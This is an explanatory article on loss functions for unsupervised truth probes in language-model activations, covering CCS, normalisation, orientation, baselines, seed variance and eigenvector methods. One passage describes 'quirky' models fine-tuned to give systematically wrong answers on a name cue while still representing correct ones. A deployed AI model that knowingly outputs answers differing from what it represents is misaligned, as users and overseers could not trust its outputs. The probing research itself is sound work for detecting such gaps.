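# Loss functions for finding truth in language model activations without labels

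## What an unsupervised truth probe is and what it is given

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to sort statements into true and false, without labels marking which statements are true. Training an ordinary classifier means minimizing the loss, a number that measures how far its guesses are from the labels. Without labels, the loss must instead measure some property that true and false statements ought to show regardless of topic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first widely known solution, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to the same question. Later losses use other formulas, but most take the same kind of input.

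### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called an activation, which the next layer updates. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes this list as a summary of the text so far. An activation has 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model common in this literature, and 4,096 in GPT-J. Probing studies mostly use the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

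A linear probe scores a statement by multiplying each number in its activation $\phi$ by a weight and adding up the products. If $\theta$ is the vector of weights, the score is $\theta \cdot \phi$. A statement scores high when its activation lies far along $\theta$, so researchers call $\theta$ a "truth direction". CCS also adds a constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b)$ can be treated like a probability.

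Linear probes seem to perform about as well as nonlinear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks, layer by layer, on three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and four datasets, and their performance curves are nearly identical.

### Why do without labels

Labels come from people, who make mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that a language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot spot. A probe trained on the same people's labels can pick up the same errors. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) focus on tasks beyond human ability, where nobody can supply good labels. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive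 Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) add a more modest advantage, which is that an unsupervised probe does not presuppose that the model sorts true from false the way people do.

A model may also represent the right answer but output a different one. To create this situation deliberately, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt said "Bob". A probe trained with correct labels could still read the right answers to hard questions from the final-layer activations on "Bob" prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.862, against 0.867 on "Alice" prompts. (AUROC is the probability that a random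 true item scores above a random false one; 0.5 is chance.) This result is weaker than it may sound, because the probe had labels and a light fine-tuning that teaches a model to err on cue may leave its earlier representations mostly intact.

### Building a contrast pair

To build a contrast pair, a researcher starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?", an example in both Burns and colleagues and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023). The researcher appends "Yes" to make one text and "No" to make another, runs the model on each, and stores the last token's activation at a chosen layer. The two activations are the contrast pair, $\phi^+$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi^-$ for the "No" text. The researcher needs to know that exactly one answer is right, but not which one. Any two exclusive answers will work, such as "Positive"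 and "Negative" for a film review.

The two texts differ in two ways. One is true and the other false, and one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe should pick up the first difference, but the second is often much larger. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately: they average all the "Yes" activations and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" activations,

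$$\tilde\phi_i^+ = \phi_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi_i^- = \phi_i^- - \mu^-.$$

They also rescale the activations, but report that this matters less.

An invented example in which each activation has only two numbers shows what the subtraction does. The first number depends on the appended word, and the second depends on the question's topic and on whether the text is true.

| Question | Right answer | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | "Yes", normalised | "No", normalised |
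|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | (5, 3) | (−5, −1) | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | (5, −3) | (−5, 1) | (0, −3) | (0, 1) |
| Is 7,919 prime? | yes | (5, 2.2) | (−5, 1.8) | (0, 2.2) | (0, 1.8) |
| Is a hot dog a sandwich? | none | (5, −2.2) | (−5, −1.8) | (0, −2.2) | (0, −1.8) |

Without the normalisation, a probe that puts all its weight on the first number gives every "Yes" text a score of 5 and every "No" text a score of −5. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.993 and 0.007. The CCS loss is then close to zero, because the two values add up to one and lie far from one half. But the probe only detects which word came last, and its answer to every question is "yes".

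Subtracting the averages removes the part of the word's effect that is the same for all questions, but not the part that varies between them. Where nearly all the right answers are "yes", it can also remove some of the truth signal. Vicidomini avoids the appended word by using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and taking the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both. When the full stop was left out, the identity of the last word leaked into the score, and the AUROC at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything, averaged 0.534 over six models instead of the 0.500 it should have been.

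### Displacement, midpoint, margin and orientation

Most losses in this field depend on two quantities for each pair. The displacement is the difference of the normalised activations, $d_i = \tilde\phi_i^+ - \tilde\phi_i^-$. The midpoint is their average, $m_i = (\tilde\phi_i^+ + \tilde\phi_i^-)/2$. For the cat question, the displacement is (0, 4) and the midpoint is (0, 1). For the prime question, they are (0, 0.4) and (0, 2).

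The probe direction in this example is $\theta = (0, 1)$, which has length one. The margin of a pair is the absolute size of its displacement along that direction, $|\theta \cdot d_i|$. It is 4 for the cats and sum pairs and 0.4 for the prime and hot dog pairs. The sign of $\theta \cdot d_i$ decides which text of the pair counts as true, a rule Fry and colleagues derive from the way CCS makes its predictions. Under this rule, the probe does not need a plane that separates all the true texts from all the false ones. For example, both texts about 7,919 have positive scores, 2.2 and 1.8, so a cut at zero would put them on the same side, but the probe still classifies the pair correctly because "Yes" scores higher than "No".

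The signs for the four questions are +, −, +, −. Reversing $\theta$ to (0, −1) changes them to −, +, −, + and leaves every margin the same. A loss without labels gives both versions the same or nearly the same value, so it cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". This choice is called the orientation. It is a single bit for the whole probe, however many pairs there are, but if that bit is wrong, an otherwise perfect probe gets every answer wrong.

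### Where labels can enter

"Unsupervised" is ambiguous here, and Vicidomini distinguishes three places where labels can come in. The first is when the dataset is built. Someone who writes "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." as a true/false pair must know which is true. Yes/no pairs require less knowledge because the builder appends "yes" and "no" to each question mechanically, but somebody still has to judge that the question has exactly one right answer.

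Vicidomini then fits the direction by taking the dominant direction of the differences between paired activations, and proves that it does not depend on which member of a pair is marked as true. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations in pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 or −1 according to the marking, so that the pair contributes $s_i d_i$. The dominant direction depends only on the sum of the products $(s_i d_i)(s_i d_i)^\top$, and since $s_i^2 = 1$, this sum is the same for every marking.

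The last steps are to orient the probe, by deciding which end of its output means "true", and to score it. Both normally require labels. Burns and colleagues score each probe in both orientations on the test set and keep the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues pick the sign with the higher AUROC. Mallen and colleagues use a separate labelled validation set, which is cleaner. Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to orient the probe without labels, using statements joined by "and" or "or", but they do not use it in their evaluations.

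A probe is unsupervised if its direction is fitted without truth labels. Vicidomini is stricter and calls the paired method only "label-free up to sign", given the paired design.

Labels can also be used less obviously, to choose which layer to probe, and accuracy can vary a lot between layers. Canavan and colleagues use the layer where CCS did best on an unmodified set of school maths problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports CCS's best accuracy over all layers and both orientations, which was 67% on the maths set GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. These figures favour CCS, since a user without labels could not have known which layer to pick.

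Vicidomini measured how high an AUROC a search over layers can reach by chance, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45 pairs of well-known facts. Vicidomini randomly swapped true and false within the pairs, reran the whole procedure and recorded the best layer's AUROC, repeating this 200 times. The average was 0.588, and the top 5% of runs reached 0.664 or more. The real labels gave 0.938, so that signal was not an artefact of the search. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 after a similar search on so few pairs could be due to chance.

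Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, raise the same problem. Fry and colleagues propose a loss with one such setting, which balances displacements against midpoints. Accuracy averaged 71.8% with a value that made the probe resemble CCS, and 75.6% with a value chosen by labelled accuracy. They say their loss currently needs labels for this reason. A choice can also be made without labels, as when Burns and colleagues train CCS ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest unsupervised loss.

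The make-up of the training set is easier to overlook. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training set in the original CCS experiments had balanced ground-truth labels. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the correct answers.

### Scores, floors and ceilings

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the oriented probe picks the right answer. AUROC uses only the ranking of the scores, so a high AUROC shows that a good cut exists but not where it is. In the example, the scores $\theta \cdot d_i$ are 4 and 0.4 for the two questions whose answer is "yes" and −4 for the one whose answer is "no". The hot dog question has no right answer, so it is left out. Both "yes" questions rank above the "no" question, so the AUROC is 1. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the AUROC at 1, but with a cut at zero the probe now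 answers "yes" to all three, and accuracy falls to two thirds.

Both numbers should be compared with a baseline, and 50% is too low. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports very high accuracy for CCS probes with random, untrained weights. The orientation bit explains a small part of this, because accuracy can never end up below 50% if one may reverse all the predictions after seeing the test labels. For coin flips on 400 test questions, the size of most test sets in Burns and colleagues, keeping the better orientation raises expected accuracy only to about 52%. Fry and colleagues found an average of 63.9% for random directions. The rest must come from the activations, where right and wrong answers differ enough for an arbitrary direction to pick up some of the difference.

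This floor depends on the property and on the scoring rule. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested random directions on a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and reports AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. It used the raw projections without choosing a sign. A direction and its reverse have AUROCs that add up to one, so the average over random directions scored this way should be near 0.5 on any data. The individual draws also stayed close to 0.5, which is informative because the scoring rule doesn't guarantee it.

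The supervised ceiling is the score of the same kind of probe trained with correct labels. Burns and colleagues report a ceiling of 83.7%, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 67.2% for the model's own calibrated answers. Their ceiling is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because the supervised probe received both activations of a pair side by side and so had twice as many weights to fit. The supervised probe used by Fry and colleagues has the same form as CCS and averages 86.7%.

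Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning until it is placed between a floor and a ceiling, so he divides the score's distance above the floor by the distance between the two. Garg's floor is what simple features of the input already predict, but the same calculation works with random directions as the floor. In the averages of Fry and colleagues, CCS's score of 71.1% looks less impressive beside 63.9% for random directions and 86.7% for supervised ones, because it covers about 31% of the distance between them. On one of their models, GPT-Neo, CCS scored 55.1%, below the 56.0% for random directions.

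### Hard pairs and ambiguous pairs

The last two questions in the example illustrate two kinds of difficulty. 7,919 is prime, and the question about it gives a hard pair because the invented model separates the two answers in the right order, but only weakly. The hot dog question gives an ambiguous pair because it has no determinate answer. A pair also counts as ambiguous if the question has an answer that the model has not learned, because the activations then contain nothing for a probe to recover.

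"Hard" in this sense describes the activations, and it need not match what people find hard. Mallen and colleagues rank addition problems by the size of the smaller number, which is sensible but doesn't directly measure how far apart a model's activations lie. Real datasets also mix facts that the model represents faintly with facts it doesn't represent at all, without marking which are which. When Vicidomini had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of often obscure facts, it produced the right completion for 32%. That is a lower bound on how many of the facts the model represents, since it may represent a fact and still continue the sentence differently. The AUROC of the single direction was 0.792 on CounterFact, against 0.938 on the well-known facts. Both kinds of fact presumably contribute to the shortfall, but the AUROC alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

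The loss cannot separate the two kinds of question either, because both have small margins along a direction that follows truth. In the example, the prime and hot dog questions each have a margin of 0.4 and a midpoint two units from zero, so a loss that depends only on those sizes must treat them alike. However, the prime question should get a definite answer, and the hot dog question should get a score near the middle.

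## The loss of Contrast-Consistent Search

CCS gives each text in a contrast pair a value between 0 and 1, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, and treats it as the probability that the text is true. If exactly one answer is right, the two values should add up to one, and one of them should be near zero. Burns and colleagues turn these requirements into two penalties,

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

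and the CCS loss is their sum, averaged over all pairs. Three pairs of values show how the terms behave.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

In the first row, the probe favors neither answer. Its two probabilities add up to one, so only the confidence term contributes to the loss. The second row is nearly ideal. In the third, the probe rates both answers as probably right, which gives a much higher loss than favoring neither.

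The invented question about 7,919 resembles the third row. With $b = 0$, its scores of 2.2 and 1.8 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86. Its loss is high, at 1.31, even though the probe answers the question correctly.

### Degenerate solutions and the symmetric confidence term

Each term alone has a useless minimum. If all the weights and the constant $b$ are zero, the probe outputs 0.5 for every text, and the consistency term is zero although the probe has learned nothing. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to prevent this degenerate solution. A large negative $b$ makes the confidence term nearly zero by pushing every output towards zero, but the probe then classifies every text as false.

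The sum rules out both. Always answering 0.5 costs 0.25, and always answering 0 costs 1. A probe that outputs the same value $k$ for every text has a loss of

$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1,$$

which is lowest at $k = 0.4$, where it equals 0.2. A CCS loss near 0.2 is therefore no achievement, since a probe can reach it while ignoring the activations.

The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term is lopsided. It is small when one of the two values is near 0, but a value near 1 does nothing to lower it. The hot dog question, with scores of −2.2 and −1.8, is the mirror image of the prime question, but its loss is only 0.59 instead of 1.31. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, see no reason to want this downward bias and replace the term with

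$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-)^2.$$

Both questions now have a loss of 0.59, and the best constants are 0.4 and 0.6. Reversing the probe by changing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. The original loss can differ slightly between the two orientations, but this difference comes from its asymmetric formula and doesn't show which end of the probe's output range means "true".

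Both versions of the confidence term remain in use. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric version, while Canavan and colleagues describe a one-sided version that is lowest when either activation lies far in the negative direction. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also gives the original formula.

Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The term suits questions with a definite answer. For an ambiguous pair, 0.5 and 0.5 might be the most sensible output, but its loss is 25 times that of 0.9 and 0.1.

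### Training and restarts

To train the probe, Burns and colleagues start from a random $\theta$ of length one and make 1,000 passes over the unlabelled pairs, adjusting $\theta$ and $b$ each time to lower the loss. The probe has only one weight per number in the activation, so training is fast.

Burns and colleagues need their ten restarts because the loss is not convex. It can have several local minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point. With the symmetric loss, if a direction $\theta$ with $b = 0$ has a low loss, its reverse, $-\theta$, has the same low loss. Halfway between them is the zero vector, which outputs 0.5 everywhere and has a loss of 0.25. If the loss were convex, its value at this midpoint could not be higher than at both $\theta$ and $-\theta$.

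Mallen and colleagues also used ten restarts. They switched to a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and found in initial experiments that the change had no significant effect on AUROC. The optimiser therefore seems to matter less than the shape of the loss and the starting point.

### How the probe answers a question

After training, both $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". They need not agree exactly, so CCS averages them,

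$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + 1 - p^-\right),$$

and answers "yes" if $\tilde p$ exceeds 0.5, once the orientation is fixed. Fry and colleagues show that this reduces to the sign of the displacement along the probe direction, the rule used in the invented example:

$$\tilde p > \tfrac{1}{2} \iff p^+ > p^- \iff \theta \cdot \tilde\phi^+ + b > \theta \cdot \tilde\phi^- + b \iff \theta \cdot d > 0.$$

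The first step is a rearrangement. The second holds because the sigmoid always increases, so the larger score gives the larger probability. In the third, $b$ cancels, leaving only the displacement $d$.

The loss depends on more than the sign of $\theta \cdot d$. Changing $b$, or lengthening $\theta$ without changing its direction, changes every probability and hence the loss, without changing any answer. The midpoint of a pair also affects the loss but not the answer. This is why the prime question can have a loss of 1.31 and still get a correct "yes". Canavan and colleagues skip the averaging and use the projected difference as the truth score.

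Real activations can also lack a clean dividing plane, like those in the invented example. Fry and colleagues plotted the activations of T5-base, a small language model, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about text passages. The boundary where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones.

The sign rule does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to determine this without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so "A and B" must be false too. The false side is therefore the one where the probe puts "A and B". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, use such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements and the probe reads it correctly.

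### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading questions and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, balanced the labels, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. Each dataset had about nine differently worded prompts. By default, they took the activations from the last token in the last layer.

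The main comparison was with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model gives the higher probability without seeing any worked examples. Because models often favour one word regardless of the question, the team also calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half of them were "yes". This helps on balanced datasets, where half the correct answers are "yes". The table gives accuracy in percent.

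| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The well-known four-point advantage over calibrated answers is an average over the remaining five models. The gain is 12.7 points on T5 but averages just under two points on the other four, and CCS does worse than calibrated answers on RoBERTa. A steadier benefit is that CCS's accuracy depends less on prompt wording. Its standard deviation across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated answers.

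The more ambitious claim was that CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the list didn't mislead most of the other models, and a list of correct answers had a qualitatively similar effect, so the odd text may have disrupted the model's answers rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. CCS was also robust only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as that of the model's own answers.

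Another test used a DeBERTa model whose output should carry little information, because the model was trained only to fill in blanks and the prompts contained none. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for answers read from the output. This is good evidence that the probe does more than repeat the output, but weaker evidence that the loss accounts for the probe's accuracy, because Fry and colleagues found that random directions in a DeBERTa model averaged 81% on Amazon reviews.

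CCS did poorly on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that was autoregressive, meaning built to predict each token from the ones before it. Bashkansky and colleagues also report poor performance on autoregressive models and look for its causes. This weakness matters because most chatbots are autoregressive. CCS is still a common point of comparison, though. For example, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 16 methods for detecting false statements in model output.

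### Sensitivity to the starting point

Reporting only the best of ten runs hides how much the runs differ. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of the autoregressive model Llama-2-7B. The probes read either the token that carries the answer or the full stop after it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the seeds, in percent.

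| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

On simple facts and reviews, the answer-token probes reach the same accuracy from every random start. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy depends heavily on the seed. In a comparison with other methods, again over 30 seeds, SNLI probes trained on the same data with the same loss scored from 49% to 90%. On RTE, another inference dataset, average accuracy is barely better than guessing.

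The probes also differ in direction. Fry and colleagues compared 20 CCS probes for each model and dataset using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.78 overall but only 0.53 for GPT-Neo, the only purely autoregressive model they tested.

Agreement between CCS probes trained from different starts doesn't show that they have found truth. In Fry and colleagues' figures for the UnifiedQA encoder on RTE, the 20 probes had an average similarity of 0.97, so they had all found nearly the same direction, but CCS accuracy was only 52%. A supervised probe on the same activations reached 70.5%, so the activations contained information about the correct answers, but CCS consistently found a different direction.

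Farquhar and colleagues reported the accuracy of all 50 of their seeds instead of picking the one with the lowest loss. In one experiment, the prompt described a character named Alice who always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. The probes differed only in their starting weights, but almost half predicted Alice's answer for those texts, while most of the others predicted the correct topic. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, also warns that results vary between runs, datasets and models, and that a user may need many trials. More trials help only if the run with the lowest loss is also the most accurate. The loss does not guarantee this, because features other than truth can satisfy it equally well, as Farquhar and colleagues prove.

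### What each term contributes

Schouten and Bloem suspected that the two-part loss might cause the instability, so they removed one term at a time and tested the result on the five datasets where CCS worked well. The last column shows results when they dropped the confidence term but blocked the degenerate solution in other ways. The figures are again mean accuracies over seeds, in percent.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, degenerate solution blocked |
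|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 9 |

The consistency term, which gives the method its name, is less important than the confidence term. On IMDB, accuracy falls from 87% to 81% without the consistency term, and to 60% without the confidence term. The consistency term also helps to make the runs agree. Without it, the standard deviation across runs on IMDB rises from 0 to 9 points.

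The set-up partly explains why the confidence term does so well alone. Its degenerate solution, a probe that classifies every text as false, requires the constant $b$, which these probes lacked. Normalisation also makes the scores average zero, so they cannot all be strongly negative.

The confidence term seems to do more than prevent the degenerate solution. A probe without $b$ can output 0.5 everywhere in only two ways. Its weights can all be zero, or it can point in a direction along which no training activation varies. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer training texts than numbers in an activation. Schouten and Bloem ruled out the first by fixing the length of $\theta$ at one, and the second by removing those directions from the data. Accuracy without the confidence term still stayed low. The same two changes did not hurt the full loss, which still reached 87% on IMDB.

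Activations have many directions along which they hardly vary, and these uninformative directions can have a lower consistency term than the truth direction simply because their scores are small. Suppose a pair has scores of 0.02 and 0.03 along one of them. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.505 and 0.5075, and the consistency term is about 0.00016. For the cats question in the invented example, the truth direction gives scores of 3 and −1, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, and a consistency term of about 0.05, which is some 300 times larger. Removing the directions with no variation does not remove those with very little.

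The confidence term counteracts this by favouring directions with large scores. Schouten and Bloem tested this by comparing the learned directions with those along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no component along those high-variance directions. Adding the confidence term increased that component, and probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation.

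Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative: the two scores of a pair should sum to nearly zero compared with how much scores vary along the probe's direction. They rewrite the objective as an eigenproblem, which can be solved exactly without a random start. CCS achieves relative consistency only indirectly, and has the drawback that its confidence term pulls the probe towards high-variance directions even when truth is not among them.

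Glia, the method in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), replaces the consistency term with entropy maximisation, which favours spread-out predictions, and gives the confidence term an adjustable exponent.

### Why the outputs are not probabilities

The loss treats $p^+$ and $p^-$ as probabilities, and both lie between 0 and 1, but they are not necessarily calibrated. If they were, answers assigned a probability of 0.9 would be right about 90% of the time. Checking this requires labels, which CCS training does not use.

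Fry and colleagues give a counterexample from UnifiedQA on BoolQ. The probe on the decoder was right 97.8% of the time, although its outputs clustered around 0.5, while the probe on the encoder produced more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time. They recommend not describing the outputs as probabilities at all.

The prediction rule explains how this can happen. If every true text has a score of 0.1 and every false one a score of −0.1, the outputs are about 0.525 and 0.475, and every answer is correct. The loss is about 0.23, which is worse than the 0.2 of a constant probe. If the scores are 5 and −5 but their signs are unrelated to truth, the outputs are 0.993 and 0.007. The loss is then almost zero, yet half the answers are wrong.

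A longer $\theta$ would make the accurate probe more confident without changing its answers, but training does not lengthen it. Fry and colleagues describe a possible reason. When the midpoints vary much more than the displacements, a long $\theta$ pushes both scores of a pair far to the same side of zero. The sigmoid then maps both to values near 1 or both to values near 0, and the consistency term becomes large. A short $\theta$ avoids this by keeping all outputs near 0.5. Low confidence may therefore reflect differences between questions, such as their topics, instead of doubt about the answers.

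Burns and colleagues chose between the encoder and the decoder by checking which generally had the lower loss, and for UnifiedQA that was the encoder. The choice made little difference in their experiments, where accuracy was 82.1% with the encoder and 81.0% with the decoder. But in experiments by Fry and colleagues, CCS averaged 68.6% on the encoder and 83.1% on the decoder. If the encoder's greater confidence also gave it the lower loss there, the same rule would have picked the less accurate half of the model.

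*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* still interprets the output probabilistically, as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. One counterexample does not prove that CCS outputs are always badly calibrated. Within a single probe, a larger displacement may well go with a more reliable answer, but measuring this requires labels.

### From yes/no questions to rankings

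Consistency also applies to rankings. If China is larger than Canada, Canada is not larger than China. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this constraint to find how a model ranks countries by size, adjectives by intensity or product reviews by sentiment.

The simplest version keeps the CCS loss and applies it to pairs of items, with "Yes" and "No" appended to a question such as whether China is larger than Canada. Eight items provide 28 comparisons, so one ranking can supply a whole training set. But the number of texts the model must process grows with the square of the number of items, and the answers can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

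Stoehr and colleagues therefore also process each item separately, with a text such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and let the probe give it a single score $f$ between 0 and 1. Sorting items by one score cannot produce a circle. Their margin loss for two items A and B is

$$\min\bigl(\max(0,\, f_A - f_B + m),\; \max(0,\, f_B - f_A + m)\bigr) = \max(0,\, m - |f_A - f_B|),$$

where $m = 0.2$ is the required gap. The left side is their formula: it computes the usual ranking penalty for both possible orders and keeps the smaller. The right side is the same quantity simplified. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 cost 0.1, and scores of 0.9 and 0.3 cost nothing. In this form the loss resembles a confidence term without a consistency term, because any direction that spreads the items far enough apart will satisfy it, whether or not it has to do with size. The triplet loss works similarly with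 three items, and is low when one item is clearly closer to the second than to the third.

A third loss uses the constraint that each rank occurs once in the whole list. The probe gives each item a row of values, and an item with rank 3 out of 4 should have the row 1, 1, 1, 0. If four items fill the four ranks, the columns must add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The consistency term compares the column sums with these targets, and the confidence term pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

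On six datasets, these probes generally ranked items better than prompting did for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2 (100 to 125 million parameters each). With MPT-7B, which is more than 50 times larger, the gap narrowed, but probing still did at least as well as prompting. The triplet loss did best on average.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the orientation problem is worse here. Stoehr and colleagues reverse a predicted order whenever the reverse scores better, and in the main experiments they do this separately for each ranking, since each has its own probe. For four items in random order, choosing the better direction afterwards raises the expected accuracy on pairs from 50% to about 69%. The datasets average between 4.5 and 9 items per ranking, so the effect is considerable, although it also applies to prompting. In a separate experiment, Stoehr and colleagues trained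 probes on some rankings and tested them on others. These probes did not score far below supervised ones, particularly on datasets with few rankings, where Stoehr and colleagues suspect that the supervised probes overfit.

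## Losses built on variance

CCS searches for its direction from random starting points, and the result can depend on which one it uses. Several other losses use only the variance of a probe's scores and the covariance between the two scores in a pair. Most of these losses have an exact solution that can be calculated directly from the same contrast pairs.

### PCA on differences

Burns and colleagues proposed the simplest of these losses alongside CCS. They reasoned that the two texts of a pair are almost identical except that one is true, so the displacement between them should mainly reflect truth. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most. Applied to displacements, it chooses the $\theta$ of length one that maximises

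$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta \cdot d_i)^2 = \theta^\top M \theta, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top.$$

The left side is the average squared margin. Setting its derivative to zero while holding the length of $\theta$ at one gives $M\theta = \kappa\theta$, which means that $\theta$ is an eigenvector of $M$. Its eigenvalue $\kappa$ equals the average squared margin along it, so the solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The probe then answers questions by the same sign rule as CCS.

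Finding this direction requires no truth labels because swapping the members of a pair doesn't change it, as Vicidomini proved. The swap turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and since $(-d_i)(-d_i)^\top = d_i d_i^\top$, $M$ stays the same.

Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of the points, which can break this invariance. This changes nothing for "Yes" minus "No" displacements, because normalisation has already made their mean zero. But suppose someone reorders the pairs so that every displacement runs from the false text to the true one. For the three invented questions that have an answer, the displacements along the truth direction become 4, 4 and 0.4, with a mean of 2.8. Subtracting the mean reduces their average square from 10.72 to 2.88, which removes nearly three quarters of the truth signal. Vicidomini avoids this problem by not subtracting the mean.

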